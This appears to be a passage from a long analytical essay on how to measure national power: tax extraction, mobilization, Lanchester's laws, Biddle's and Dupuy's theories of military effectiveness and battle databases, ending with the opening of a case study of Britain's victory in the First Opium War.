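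Scholars also disagree about how to compare two countries' scores over time. In an exchange with Beckley, Joshua Shifrinson objected that Beckley had inferred American strength from the growing absolute gap between the United States and China, when their relative shares matter more. Suppose one country goes from 100 to 150 while its rival goes from 10 to 50. The gap has widened from 90 to 100, but the rival has gone from a tenth of the leader's strength to a third. Shifrinson has the stronger position for predicting a contest between the two, because a lead of 100 means much less against an opponent with 50 than a lead of 90 does against an opponent with 10.

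Kitchen agrees that GDP wrongly ignores welfare costs, but he doesn't think a better formula solves the problem, because different kinds of power have no common unit. The United States has more military aircraft than the next five countries combined and is at the centre of the world's payment systems, while China dominates the technology for sending electricity over very long distances. Neither can readily exchange one of these advantages for another. He recommends studying each area of competition separately and then simulating particular confrontations. That would be better than any index for planning against China today, but it is much harder to do for dozens of wars across two centuries, where a crude measure that can be checked against results is still useful.

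Even a perfect estimate of the surplus would show only what a government could spend. In 1980 Japan scored 32 percent of the American level on Beckley's measure, roughly double the Soviet Union's highest score, but Japan's military spending was 6 percent of America's.

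## The case that the state decides how much of a population can be used

In 1980 Japan's government could have paid for much larger forces but chose not to. Many other rulers have wanted a bigger army and ruled a society that could have supported one, but couldn't get the money or the men out of it. On the third view of power, which puts extraction capacity first, this inability is usually why a populous country is weak.

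To tax a farmer, a government has to know that he exists, estimate what he can pay, send someone to collect it and stop the collector from keeping it. To conscript his sons, it needs a register of young men and some way of finding the ones who hide. Borrowing depends on taxation, because lenders want to know where the repayments will come from. A state with 1 million a year to spare can pay the interest on a debt of 20 million at 5 percent, but on less than 7 million at 15 percent. The Ottoman government had to pay 12 to 15 percent interest until the middle of the nineteenth century, and more in wartime, according to Karaman and Pamuk's *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914* (2010). The Dutch Republic ran up a large public debt at far lower rates.

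### Measuring extraction

A.F.K. Organski, who thought population mattered most in the long run, also helped to devise the best-known measure of extraction. In *Estimating Outcomes and Consequences of Interstate Wars*, a report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Organski and Kugler (1977) argued that past errors in predicting who would win wars came from having no measure of how effective governments were. One of their examples was the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, which Israel won in six days even though Egypt had 61 percent of the two countries' combined gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, and 73 percent of their combined strength on an index built like CINC.

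They called the missing factor political development, meaning a government's capacity to reach into its society and extract resources from it. This is different from democracy, and a dictatorship may have plenty of it. They tried to measure reach from election data but gave up, because voting didn't show how far a government reached. Nearly every Soviet adult voted and lived under close state control, but East African villagers might also vote and have no other contact with their government.

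They had more success with taxes. The ratio of taxes to output is misleading on its own, because some economies are easier to tax than others. A government can collect royalties from a few oil companies with little effort, but it struggles to tax farmers who eat what they grow. Organski and Kugler therefore estimated what share of output a government would normally collect, given the size of the country's mining, export and farming sectors. They then calculated

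tax effort = actual tax ratio ÷ expected tax ratio

Organski and Kugler measured a country's power by multiplying its output by its tax effort, and they also took account of foreign aid. A tax effort score of 1 is normal for a country's kind of economy. In 1970 Israel and North Vietnam scored well above 1, and Mexico and Bolivia well below it.

Suppose country A has an output of 150 and collects 15 percent of it in taxes, where 20 percent would be normal. Country B has an output of 100 and collects 20 percent, where 10 percent would be normal. A's tax effort is 0.75 and B's is 2, so their weighted outputs are 112.5 and 200. B looks much stronger, even though A's government collects more money, 22.5 against 20. The weighting makes sense only if a government that is unusually good at taxing is also unusually good at getting other things out of its people, such as soldiers, which is plausible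 but a further assumption.

Organski and Kugler tested the measure on the Arab–Israeli wars, Vietnam, Korea and the border war between India and China. They chose these conflicts because older measures would have got them wrong, so even if their measure got all four right, we would not know how well it works in general.

The index also worked badly for comparing very different countries, because it scored each government against the norm for its kind of economy. Kugler and later co-authors replaced it with absolute political extraction (APE), which *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes. APE starts from how far a government's revenue falls short of the most it could feasibly collect. Tax economists estimate the same maximum. Fenochietto, Pessino and Fenochietto (2026) estimated it for 123 countries, and Langford and Ohlenburg (2016) found that in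 2009 actual revenue ranged from 38 percent of the maximum in Guatemala to 90 percent in Sweden.

Nobody can observe the maximum directly, so these researchers estimate it from the countries that collect the most relative to the structure of their economies. In logarithms, the model is

actual revenue = maximum revenue + u − v

where u is random noise and v is the government's shortfall, which can't be negative. The extraction score is e^(−v). A government at its maximum has v = 0 and scores 1, and one with v = 0.5 collects about 61 percent of what it could.

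Besides taxes, APE takes into account what a government gives back to its people, using life expectancy as a proxy. Fisunoglu and colleagues rescale life expectancy to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by the extraction score, and multiply GDP by the result. Life expectancy is a questionable part of a measure of power, since a government that starves its people to build an army will get a lower score as its army grows. Fisunoglu and Kang (2023), in *Relative political capacity*, have since published a related absolute measure in a dataset covering 168 countries from 1960 to 2018.

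Both versions also make it hard to distinguish a government that can't raise taxes from one that doesn't want to. When Fisunoglu and colleagues weight GDP by APE, China nearly equals the United States around 2019, partly because the American score fell after 2010. American voters and politicians have often preferred low taxes, but the United States raised them enormously during the Second World War. A peacetime tax record may be a poor guide to what a government could collect if its survival depended on it.

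### Why a larger territory can yield less per head

Some governments keep taxes low because they can't safely raise them. Sng (2014), in *Size and dynastic decline*, argues that Qing China was in this position because of its size. Sng's 2011 draft of the paper gives every step of the argument.

The model has a ruler, officials who collect taxes, a local elite and a mass of peasants. The ruler sets the tax rate but can't collect the money in person. Each official also collects an illegal surcharge for himself, but only from peasants, because the elite could complain to the court. A larger surcharge brings him more money but makes the ruler more likely to find out and punish him, so he raises it until the extra money is no longer worth the extra risk.

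The ruler of a large country knows less about what officials are doing. When rebels captured the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to travel about 1,000 kilometres to Beijing. Local conditions also vary more across a large territory, so the ruler can't easily tell theft from a sensible adjustment to them. Officials therefore run less risk of being caught, and they set a higher surcharge.

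The peasants will revolt if the tax and the surcharge together take more than a certain share of their income. The ruler can't stop the surcharge, so he has to leave room for it:

ruler's tax rate = the most that peasants will bear − officials' surcharge

The state therefore collects little from peasants who pay a lot. It also employs fewer officials, because each one brings in less revenue.

Economic growth can make this worse. When peasants produce more, every percentage point of surcharge is worth more to an official, so he raises it and the ruler has to cut the tax rate again. Suppose that peasants will bear 30 percent in total, that the surcharge officials choose rises in proportion to output, and that it is twice as high where monitoring is poor. Leaving out the elite, the model gives:

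| Monitoring | Output | Surcharge | Tax rate | State revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Good | 125 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 21.9 |
| Poor | 100 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Poor | 125 | 25% | 5% | 6.3 |

The peasants lose 30 percent of their income in every row. When output grows by a quarter, the well-informed ruler's revenue rises slightly, while the poorly informed ruler's revenue falls by more than a third.

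Neither harsher punishments nor higher salaries work well for the ruler in the model. Honest officials sometimes look guilty, so severe penalties drive them out of the service. Higher salaries cost too much when the ruler rarely catches anyone. If an official can extort $1,000 with a one-in-five chance of losing both the money and his salary, honesty pays better only when the salary is above $4,000.

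Sng tested the model on 1820 data from Chinese prefectures, a level of local government. Land tax per head fell with distance from Beijing. So did the number of counties in a given area, even allowing for population density, which suggests that the state had less of a local presence far from the capital. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, the capitals of earlier dynasties, made little difference to the number of counties, so the pattern doesn't seem to be left over from older borders. Sng cites an estimate that county magistrates alone took more in illegal income in the early nineteenth century than the state received in tax silver. Sng and Moriguchi also found that China taxed less per head than Japan, and that the shogunate's revenue kept pace with population while Qing revenue shrank after 1750.

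These findings fit the model but don't rule out simpler explanations. The Qing fixed the land tax in silver and hardly changed it, so inflation and population growth would have reduced revenue per head even if every official had been honest. Sng answers that Qing emperors kept taxes low because they had to, even when they gave Confucian reasons.

Russia fits the model less well. It was also enormous, and in 1750 it had one civilian official for every 10,000 people, hardly better than China's one for every 11,250. Yet its army grew from 52,000 men in 1700 to 408,000 in 1780, according to the figures Karaman and Pamuk use. The Russian state made villages hand over recruits, so it didn't need to raise enough tax to hire soldiers at market wages. A large territory probably makes tax collection harder everywhere, but a state that can conscript men may still build a large army.

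### Revenue in Europe and the Ottoman Empire

Karaman and Pamuk compared the Ottoman central government's revenue with that of nine European states. In the sixteenth century, most European governments collected less than 5 percent of national income. By the 1780s most collected between 5 and 10 percent, and a few, including Britain and the Netherlands, collected more. Ottoman cash revenue probably stayed below 4 percent throughout. Per person, it never exceeded three days' pay a year for an unskilled building worker in Istanbul. Between 1700 and 1780, the Ottoman army shrank slightly, from 130,000 men to 120,000, while Austria's grew from 62,000 to 253,000 and Prussia's from 37,000 to 181,000.

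Population explains some of the gap in total revenue, since the Ottoman Empire stayed at around 20 million people while most of its rivals grew. But the surplus view has trouble explaining why European governments collected a rising share of income. Outside Britain and the Netherlands, income per head rose little during these centuries, so most governments can't have collected a larger share simply because their people had more to spare.

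Much of the increase came from removing middlemen from tax collection. In eighteenth-century England, about 90 percent of the tax people paid reached the central treasury, compared with about 40 percent in France before the Revolution. The Ottoman treasury's share of the total tax burden fell from 46 percent in 1527–28 to 25 percent in 1661–62, because the government relied on local notables and private tax collectors who kept the rest.

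Small, densely populated states such as Venice and the Dutch Republic collected the most tax per head, as Sng's model would predict. But they also had more towns, trade and coin in circulation, all of which make taxes easier to collect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Economic historians, among them Mark Dincecco, have found that the absolute monarchies of France and Spain taxed less than England and the Netherlands did. A common explanation is that parliaments agreed to higher taxes in return for control over how the ruler spent them. But revenue can also grow without a parliament. The Ottoman Empire had none for nearly all of the period between the 1780s and the First World War, when its central revenue, measured in silver, rose more than fifteenfold. Karaman and Pamuk attribute the increase mainly to a modern army, better administration and railways, which helped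 the central government take back revenue from middlemen.

### The levée en masse

Revolutionary France shows how quickly a state can start using more of the same population. In August 1793, with foreign armies on French soil and several regions in revolt, the National Convention decreed the levée en masse, or mass levy. Unmarried men aged 18 to 25 were the first who had to join the army. The decree also gave everyone else a task. Married men would forge weapons, women would sew tents and children would turn old linen into bandages.

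France's royal army had about 183,000 men in 1780. By the summer of 1794, the Republic's army had more than a million on paper and perhaps 750,000 present. The population had barely grown, and the economy was in much worse shape. The share of people in the army had therefore risen about fourfold, and neither population nor surplus can explain the increase.

The decree was only one cause of the army's growth. Volunteers had joined in 1791 and 1792, and an order in February 1793 to raise 300,000 men had already enlarged the army, but it also provoked a civil war in the Vendée, a region in western France. France could not sustain the effort. By 1797 the army had shrunk to around 400,000 men, and much of it was living off conquered territory.

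French tax receipts had collapsed after 1789, and the government paid for the war by printing money and seizing supplies. The French state would have looked weak by its tax revenue just as it was raising the largest army in Europe. A state can be good at conscription while being bad at taxation, so it makes sense to measure them separately. The TransResearch Consortium's *Political performance measures*, a set of indices that Kugler's collaborators maintain, includes one called reach, which measures a government's capacity to mobilize the people it controls.

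### How much of the population served

The share of their population that states have mobilized has varied enormously. The Qing troop numbers in the table come from Sng. The other rows use commonly cited estimates, and historians would dispute most of them.

| Case | Troops | Population | Share | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China, 1839 | 800,000 | about 400 million | 0.2% | Official strength; many units had fewer men than their rolls listed |
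| Russia, 1904–05 | 1.3–1.4 million | about 143 million | 1% | Only men used against Japan; perhaps 1.5–2% with the troops kept elsewhere |
| Japan, 1904–05 | 1.1–1.2 million | about 47 million | 2.5% | Everyone who served during the war; fewer served at any one time |
| France, 1794 | 750,000 to 1.1 million | about 28 million | 3–4% | The lower figure is men present, the higher one men on paper |
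| Dutch Republic, 1670s | 70,000–110,000 | about 1.9 million | 4–6% | Army only; many of the soldiers were foreigners |
| Soviet Union, 1944–45 | 11–12 million | about 195 million before the war | 6% | Higher as a share of the people it still controlled after the German invasion |
| Germany, 1943 | about 9.5 million | about 80 million | 12% | Depends on how one counts annexed territories and foreign volunteers |
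| Mongols under Chinggis Khan | 95,000–130,000 | 0.7–1 million | 10–19% | Population is a guess; units were often under strength, and some later ones weren't Mongol |

Even on the lowest estimate for the Mongols, the share of their people under arms was about fifty times that of Qing China. A difference of that size could offset a fiftyfold lead in population. Smaller differences matter too. Russia had about three times Japan's population but sent only slightly more men to the war between them.

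A state may, however, mobilize a low share of its population for reasons other than weakness. In 1839 the Qing faced no invasion on the scale of Hitler's, and Russia in 1904 had to keep troops on its western borders. Measuring how many people a state *could* mobilize requires observing it in a war it was desperate to win. The shares for France in 1794 and the Soviet Union in the 1940s are better measures of this, because both were fighting to survive.

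A high share doesn't always come from the kind of state Organski and Kugler had in mind, either. The Mongols had the highest share and very little bureaucracy. Their men learned to ride and shoot as part of ordinary life, and women and children could look after the herds while the men were away. The Dutch used taxes and loans to hire foreigners, and so got soldiers their own population couldn't easily have supplied. Germany could put one person in eight into uniform partly because it forced millions of foreigners to work in its farms and factories.

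### Can a poor country mobilize?

Fisunoglu and colleagues think a government can mobilize its people effectively at almost any level of income. They reject the surplus view that a country living close to subsistence has few people to spare for war. Their example is North Vietnam, which was far poorer than South Vietnam but eventually conquered it. Organski and Kugler's figures for 1970 seem to support the claim, because North Vietnam's tax effort was among the highest in the sample.

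North Vietnam shows that a poor country can fight a long war, but it's a weaker example than it looks. The Soviet Union and China supplied most of its heavy weapons, so it partly drew on the surplus of larger countries. Its tax figures are also hard to compare with those of a market economy. In a planned economy, the profits of state enterprises go to the government, which raises revenue even if officials are no better at taxing people.

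By the early 1970s, South Vietnam had around a million men under arms, including local forces, out of fewer than 20 million people. That was probably a larger share than the North had in its regular army, and American money paid for much of this force. South Vietnam also had more income than the North and still lost, so neither its surplus nor the share of its people it mobilized explains the result.

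Statistics on the great powers can't settle the dispute. Across the countries and years that Fisunoglu and colleagues compared, starting in 1980, surplus domestic product and GDP weighted by APE had a correlation of 0.95, and each had a correlation of 0.98 with plain GDP. Year-to-year changes in the first two measures had a correlation of only 0.46, but it would be difficult to connect those small changes to the outcomes of wars. Fisunoglu and colleagues recommend plain GDP for long-term comparisons because it is simpler and more widely available.

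The best test would be wars in which the two views favour opposite sides, such as a poor country with an effective government against a richer one with a weak government. Researchers would have to measure extraction before the fighting began, count foreign aid separately, and include every such war, not just the surprising ones. They could also compare how long each side kept its army in the field. If the surplus view is right, a poor state may be able to conscript much of its population, but it should run short of food or money within a few years unless an ally or a conquered territory provides them. A poor but well-run state should be able to keep fighting if extraction capacity is what matters.

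Single cases can be hard to interpret even with this test. Russia called up about 15 million men in the First World War, nearly a tenth of its population, and bread protests broke out in 1917. The shortages reflected a failure of extraction, although the protests suggest an exhausted surplus. Russia had stopped most of its grain exports and still had a good deal of grain in the countryside, but the government couldn't get enough of it from the peasants or move it to the cities by rail.

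## The case that skill in using forces outweighs numbers

A state that has raised a large army can still waste it. In August 1914, two Russian armies invaded East Prussia, where they faced a single German army with about half their combined strength. The Germans left a thin screen in front of one Russian army, moved most of their troops against the other, and destroyed it near Tannenberg within a week. The Russians had been short of food and had sent uncoded orders by radio. On the fourth view of power, results like this depend mainly on force employment, or how an army uses what it has.

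How much better a small army has to be to match a large one depends on how much each extra soldier adds to the large army's strength. The best-known model gives numbers even more weight than the simple product in the first section does.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two models of how armies wear each other down. In the first, every soldier can see the enemy and aim at him. Let A and B be the numbers of troops still fighting in the two armies, and let a and b be the number of enemies that one soldier of each army puts out of action per hour. Then

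dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = bB/(aA), or

aA dA = bB dB

Integrating both sides shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, army B runs out of soldiers first, and if it is negative, army A does. An army's strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law.

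Suppose A has three times as many troops as B. For B to win, each of its soldiers has to be more than nine times as effective as one of A's, because 3² = 9. A's numbers help it in two ways, since it has three times as many people shooting and B has three times as many people to shoot. If 3,000 soldiers fight 1,000 of equal quality to the finish, the larger army loses only about 170.

In the second model, soldiers fire into an area without seeing whom they hit, as when artillery shells a wood. A larger army still does more shooting, but it also gives the enemy more people to hit by chance:

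dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Now dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB stays constant and B needs to be only three times as effective. Under this linear law, 3,000 soldiers who destroy a force of 1,000 equally effective soldiers lose 1,000 of their own. It also roughly describes hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, where a battle is a series of duels and the men at the back can't reach anyone.

Even under the square law, a good general can reduce the disadvantage of having fewer troops by fighting the enemy one part at a time, as the Germans did at Tannenberg. If A has three times as many troops as B, B's soldiers need to be nine times as effective (3²) to match A's whole army at once. If B fights that army in three equal groups, one after another, its soldiers need to be only three times as effective (1² + 1² + 1²), as under the linear law.

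Neither law fits real battles well. Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, summarized five attempts to fit the equations to detailed records from the Second World War and Korea. One found that the linear law best fitted the first ten days of the Ardennes campaign, but another found that none of the basic equations fitted the whole campaign. Two studies of the Battle of Kursk found no better fit. This isn't surprising, because the equations assume that everyone fights all the time at a constant rate, while real soldiers spend much of a battle moving, waiting or hiding. The nine-to-one figure is best treated as a pessimistic case for the smaller army.

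### Biddle's modern system

Hiding is central to the political scientist Stephen Biddle's theory in *Military Power* (2004). The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that Biddle sorted existing theories of victory by whether they stress numbers, technology or force employment (how forces are used), and thought that none had solid empirical support.

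Biddle starts from the firepower of modern weapons. By 1914, machine guns and artillery could kill most troops who crossed open ground in large groups before they reached the enemy. Later weapons have mainly increased the distance at which this can happen. An army can survive such fire only by exposing fewer of its people to it. By 1918, the best armies had learned to do this, using methods Biddle calls the modern system.

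An attacking army that uses the modern system moves in small, spread-out groups from one piece of cover to the next. While one group moves, others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down, which soldiers call suppression. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together because each protects the others from threats they can't handle alone. Junior leaders must make many decisions themselves because no general can direct dozens of scattered groups. On a larger scale, the attacker concentrates troops on a short stretch of front and accepts weakness elsewhere. A defender using the system places positions one behind another over many kilometres and keeps reserves to counterattack.

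Suppose 30,000 soldiers advance in the open and lose 80 percent of their strength before they reach the enemy, leaving 6,000. An army of 10,000 that uses cover and suppressive fire well enough to lose only 20 percent arrives with 8,000. In Biddle's theory, superior numbers can be decisive in one battle and almost irrelevant in another because their value depends on whether an army can keep its soldiers alive long enough to fight.

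The modern system is hard to learn, and some governments don't want their armies to learn it. It requires sergeants and lieutenants who can act without orders, which a ruler who fears his own army may find threatening. Defence in depth also means giving up some territory at first, which is unpopular with the people who live there.

Biddle tested the theory on three operations. In March 1918, German assault groups broke through British lines on the western front, although the weapons of the time supposedly favoured the defender. The Germans had more troops there, but so had many earlier attackers who had gained almost nothing. In July 1944, three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen in Operation Goodwood, after an enormous air bombardment. They sent massed tanks with little infantry against a deep German defence, and lost several hundred tanks for an advance of a few miles.

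The third case was the 1991 Gulf War. The prominent forecasts of American casualties were all more than twice the true figure, and most were over ten times too high. Biddle blamed the errors on analysts who had counted Iraqi troops and tanks without considering how well Iraq would use them. In a computer simulation of one of the tank battles, American losses rose sharply when he corrected Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, without changing the weapons.

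He also reported that standard measures of national capability predicted military outcomes no better than a coin flip. In Beckley's tests, the same kind of measure was right in about 70 percent of wars, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on which conflicts and outcomes one counts.

Three operations are a small sample, and the Gulf War is a poor test because so many factors favoured the winner. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), a blog post on the book, notes that Biddle himself considered the result over-determined, since the coalition would probably have won through its technology however either side had used its forces. Judging whether an army used the modern system is also partly subjective, and a historian who knows that an attack failed will more easily notice that the tanks were badly handled.

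A review of the book, also titled *Military Power* (2005), takes Biddle to mean that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology. Biddle's introduction makes the stronger claim that it mattered more than either in twentieth-century warfare. The evidence seems good enough to support the weaker claim. The theory also applies only to land war between substantial armies since about 1900. It therefore covers Japan's war with Russia but not the Opium Wars, the Dutch wars or the Mongols, whose tactics predate the machine gun.

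### Dupuy's arithmetic

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, tried to measure skill directly. He estimated each side's combat power by multiplying its troops by factors for weapons and posture, meaning whether they were attacking or defending and from what kind of position. He then compared this theoretical ratio with what happened and gave the difference to the quality of the troops and their leaders:

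relative effectiveness = actual power ratio ÷ theoretical power ratio

*Technology and the Human Factor in War* (Dupuy, 1997) analyzes the Battle of Antietam in the American Civil War. The Union general George McClellan attacked with 89,000 men, and Robert E. Lee defended with 39,000.

| Step | Union : Confederate |
|---|---|
| Troops alone | 2.3 : 1 |
| After allowing for the Confederates' defensive position | 1.4 : 1 |
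| Actual performance | 1 : 1.16 |

Dupuy based the last figure on ground held, casualties and whether each side achieved its mission. For Lee's side, the theoretical ratio was 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.71, so the Confederates' relative effectiveness was 1.16 ÷ 0.71, or 1.63. Dupuy thought the soldiers on both sides were equally good, so he attributed the whole advantage to Lee's generalship.

This describes the battle but doesn't explain why Lee held his ground. Dupuy calculated the 1.63 from the battle's result, which he had to judge for himself. Many historians call Antietam a draw or a Union victory, because Lee retreated to Virginia the following night. If Dupuy had scored it that way, Lee's 1.63 would have been lower.

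The method would be much more convincing if a value calculated from one battle predicted the next, but a test on the fighting at Belleau Wood in 1918 suggests that it may not. The Dupuy Institute, which carries on Dupuy's work, reports that the US Marines were usually more effective than the Germans, but that the size of the advantage varied a lot. In one engagement, Dupuy's model predicted a draw, but the Germans stopped the attack with heavy losses. The model could reproduce this result only by assuming that the Germans were 2.3 times as effective as the Americans.

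Dupuy's stronger cases are those where an advantage persisted. By his estimate, about 6,400 British troops landed in the Falklands in 1982 and defeated some 13,000 Argentines without better technology, although perhaps only half of the troops on the islands fought. He also found that German troops outfought the Western Allies by a factor of about 1.2 over many engagements from 1943 to 1945, and that during one German corps's attack at Kursk, 100 German soldiers were worth about 240 Soviet ones. Germany still lost at Kursk, and Dupuy thought Soviet numbers were the only reason.

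Kursk also shows that casualty figures can be a misleading guide to who is winning. In that attack, every 100 Germans inflicted 5.15 casualties a day and every 100 Soviets inflicted 1.11, a ratio of 4.6. Dupuy's rule of thumb was that this ratio is roughly the square of relative effectiveness, as Lanchester's square law implies. Under that law, an army whose soldiers each inflict 4.6 times as many casualties is evenly matched with an enemy that has only about 2.1 times as many troops, since 2.1² is about 4.6. A large advantage in skill may therefore make up for only a moderate disadvantage in numbers.

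### What the records of battles show

Dupuy's research organization also compiled the largest database of battles, CDB90, for the US Army. It covers 660 battles from 1600 to 1982. Yigit sorted 543 of them by force ratio, here the number of attackers divided by the number of defenders. The table merges his three categories for ratios between 1 and 1.5.

| Force ratio | Battles | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
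| 3 or more | 106 | 68% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 38 | 66% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 63 | 62% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 88 | 61% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 104 | 49% |
| 1 or less | 144 | 51% |

Attackers with no numerical advantage won half the time, while those with at least three times as many troops won about two-thirds of the time. The Dupuy Institute reports that in an earlier Army count of 598 battles, attackers with that advantage won 74 percent of the time. The data suggest that numbers help, but they don't support the old military rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers to succeed.

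*Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Biddle and Long, 2004) found that numbers had less effect than this. It analyzed the 223 twentieth-century battles in the database that had complete enough information, after removing duplicates. It measured success by the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. The attacker's share of the troops had no statistically significant effect on this ratio in any of the three regressions. Average schooling, recent coups and the two countries' main religions explained far more in the fullest regression.

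Most of that explanatory power came from the religious categories, which Biddle and Long used as a rough proxy for culture. Two of the most important categories amounted to Israel against Arab forces, and the United States against Japan and North Korea. When they left out all the religious categories, the share of variation the regression explained fell from 42 to 8 percent, and schooling was no longer significant. Something about these armies besides their numbers and equipment clearly mattered. It may well have been skill, but the database has no direct measure of force employment, so the regression can't confirm it.

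The loss-exchange ratio is also a poor measure of whether numbers win battles, because a large army can lose several soldiers for each enemy it kills and still take or hold the ground, as the Soviets did at Kursk. Biddle and Long mention two other studies of the same database that looked at who won instead of who lost more men, and these found that numbers mattered more. Biddle and Long prefer casualties because they can be counted objectively, whereas the database's coders didn't explain how they decided who won. This is a fair reason to distrust the coders' judgments, but it doesn't make casualties a good substitute for them.

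The data also contain many errors. When Army historians checked 159 entries from eight of the battles in 1984, they judged 67 percent of them wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The Army then revised the database twice. Biddle and Long checked 33 entries themselves and found six that were off by at least 20 percent. The political scientist Michael Desch argued that errors like these undermine findings from the database. Biddle and Long reply that random errors hide real relationships more often than they create false ones. This is a good defence of their findings about schooling and coups, but not of their finding that numbers have no effect, because random errors in the troop figures could have hidden a real effect.

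### Why battles make numbers look less useful than they are

In *Do numbers always win?*, Thornton collected figures for 486 battles from Wikipedia and found that the larger army won 51 percent of them. Some of the data are dubious. Where an entry gave several numbers for one side, Thornton's program averaged the first, the largest, the median and the sum, so an army that Wikipedia described in detail could get a very strange total. Wikipedia's editors are also more likely to write about a surprising victory than about a large force easily crushing a small one.

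A more basic problem is selection, which also distorts the record of wars. A general with 1,000 men who sees 10,000 coming will normally retreat, stay behind his walls or surrender, so there is no battle to count. In Thornton's data, the sizes of the opposing armies had a correlation of 0.78, so large armies mostly fought other large armies. The 51 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if generals regularly attacked enemies ten times as numerous.

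Commanders also send more troops where they expect more resistance. Suppose a general attacks only when he has a 60 percent chance of winning. In open country he needs as many troops as the enemy, but against a fortified ridge he needs four times as many. He will win 60 percent of both kinds of attack, and a statistician who doesn't know about the ridges will conclude that the extra troops were useless. CDB90 includes an extreme case from Okinawa in 1945, where about 21,000 attackers failed to take the Kakazu ridge area from 3,000 Japanese in caves and tunnels.

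Skill can also hide the effect of numbers, because a good army can risk attacking with fewer troops. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, attackers with at least three times the defender's numbers won one battle out of five, while attackers with no numerical advantage won eleven out of fifteen. Most of the attackers with no advantage were Israeli. Because the more skilled attackers in that war tended to have lower force ratios, a table that leaves out skill makes numbers look harmful. It isn't evidence that the Israelis would have done worse with more men.

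All of these biases make numbers look less useful than they are, so their true effect is probably larger than Yigit's table suggests. Thornton also warns against assuming that what holds for battles holds for wars. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), which studied whole wars, found that relative military capability was the most reliable predictor of victory. A side that loses most battles can still win the war if it can replace its losses and the enemy can't.

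### Where skill comes from

Scholars who stress the surplus, such as Beckley, think skill mostly depends on wealth, which would make the fourth view of power largely another form of the second. Training uses up fuel, ammunition and machinery. The engines of Soviet T-62 tanks reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept many of its tanks in storage and crews got little practice in them. Rich countries also have more mechanics, engineers and managers to recruit. When income per head is added to Biddle and Long's regression, it predicts casualty ratios well, and schooling and the categories for Israel and for America's Asian wars are no longer statistically significant.

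But wealth can't be the whole explanation. The United States was much richer per head than Germany in 1944, yet by Dupuy's estimates German troops fought somewhat better. Coups also remain significant in the regression after controlling for income. A government that fears a coup may purge good officers, promote loyal ones and forbid units to talk to each other, which protects the ruler but makes the army worse at fighting. Biddle and Long see schooling and relations between soldiers and politicians as deeper causes of force employment. If they are right, skill depends partly on political choices, and those choices can leave even a rich state with an army that fights poorly.

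It still helps to treat skill separately when explaining a particular war. A surplus can pay for training years before the war, but it doesn't determine whether officers practise difficult manoeuvres or parades. Historians can often find out which without looking at who won.

### Drones

Small drones have made it much harder to hide, which seriously challenges Biddle's theory. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. If a drone can follow a single soldier into a ditch, dispersion and cover protect him less than they did in 1918. But troops who gather in the open are in even more danger than before, as Biddle would expect.

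The same study suggests that both mass and skill matter in using drones. Between 60 and 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. An army needs many drones as a result, but if a better pilot hits with 40 percent of them instead of 20 percent, it needs only half as many for the same number of hits. Drones let a country replace some soldiers with factory output, though Ukraine's shortage of infantry shows that they haven't replaced the soldiers who hold ground.

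## Why Qing China lost to a Britain with far fewer people

When the First Opium War (1839–42) began, China had about 400 million people and the United Kingdom, including Ireland, had about 27 million. China's population was 13 or 15 times as large, depending on the estimate used for China. But Britain produced more per head, collected far more tax from each person and had better-trained forces, so the surplus, the state and skill may each help explain its victory. To test these explanations, we need to find where China's lead in numbers disappeared.

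The war began over opium, which British merchants bought in India and smuggled into China. In 1839 the Daoguang emperor sent an official, Lin Zexu, to stop the smuggling at Guangzhou (Canton), the one port where the Qing allowed Western ships to trade. Lin confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, and the British government sent a fleet to demand compensation and better trading terms.

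### From Guangzhou to the Grand Canal

The expedition arrived in June 1840 with about 4,000 soldiers, sixteen warships and four armed steamers. Even after reinforcements, Britain never had more than about 20,000 men in China, counting sailors. The British took the island of Zhoushan and sailed north towards Beijing, and the emperor agreed to talks. When the talks failed, they broke through the forts at Humen, which guarded the river below Guangzhou, and in May 1841 they made the city pay them to leave. Later that year they captured Xiamen, Zhenhai and Ningbo, further up the coast.

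Capturing ports didn't win the British the treaty they wanted, because the emperor didn't depend on those ports. In 1842 they turned to the Yangtze. They passed the forts at Wusong in June, took Shanghai, and on 21 July stormed Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. The canal carried tax grain from the south to Beijing. With the canal cut and a British fleet off Nanjing, Qing negotiators signed the Treaty of Nanjing on 29 August. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

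The table gives commonly cited figures for four of the battles. The Qing numbers are rough.

| Battle | British force | Qing force | British killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humen, February 1841 | 1,037 men, 12 ships | 2,000 | 0 |
| Zhenhai, October 1841 | 2,098 men, 10 ships | 8,000–9,000 | 3 |
| Wusong, June 1842 | 14 ships | 4,000–5,000 | 3 |
| Zhenjiang, July 1842 | 6,907 men | 3,000–4,000 | 37 |

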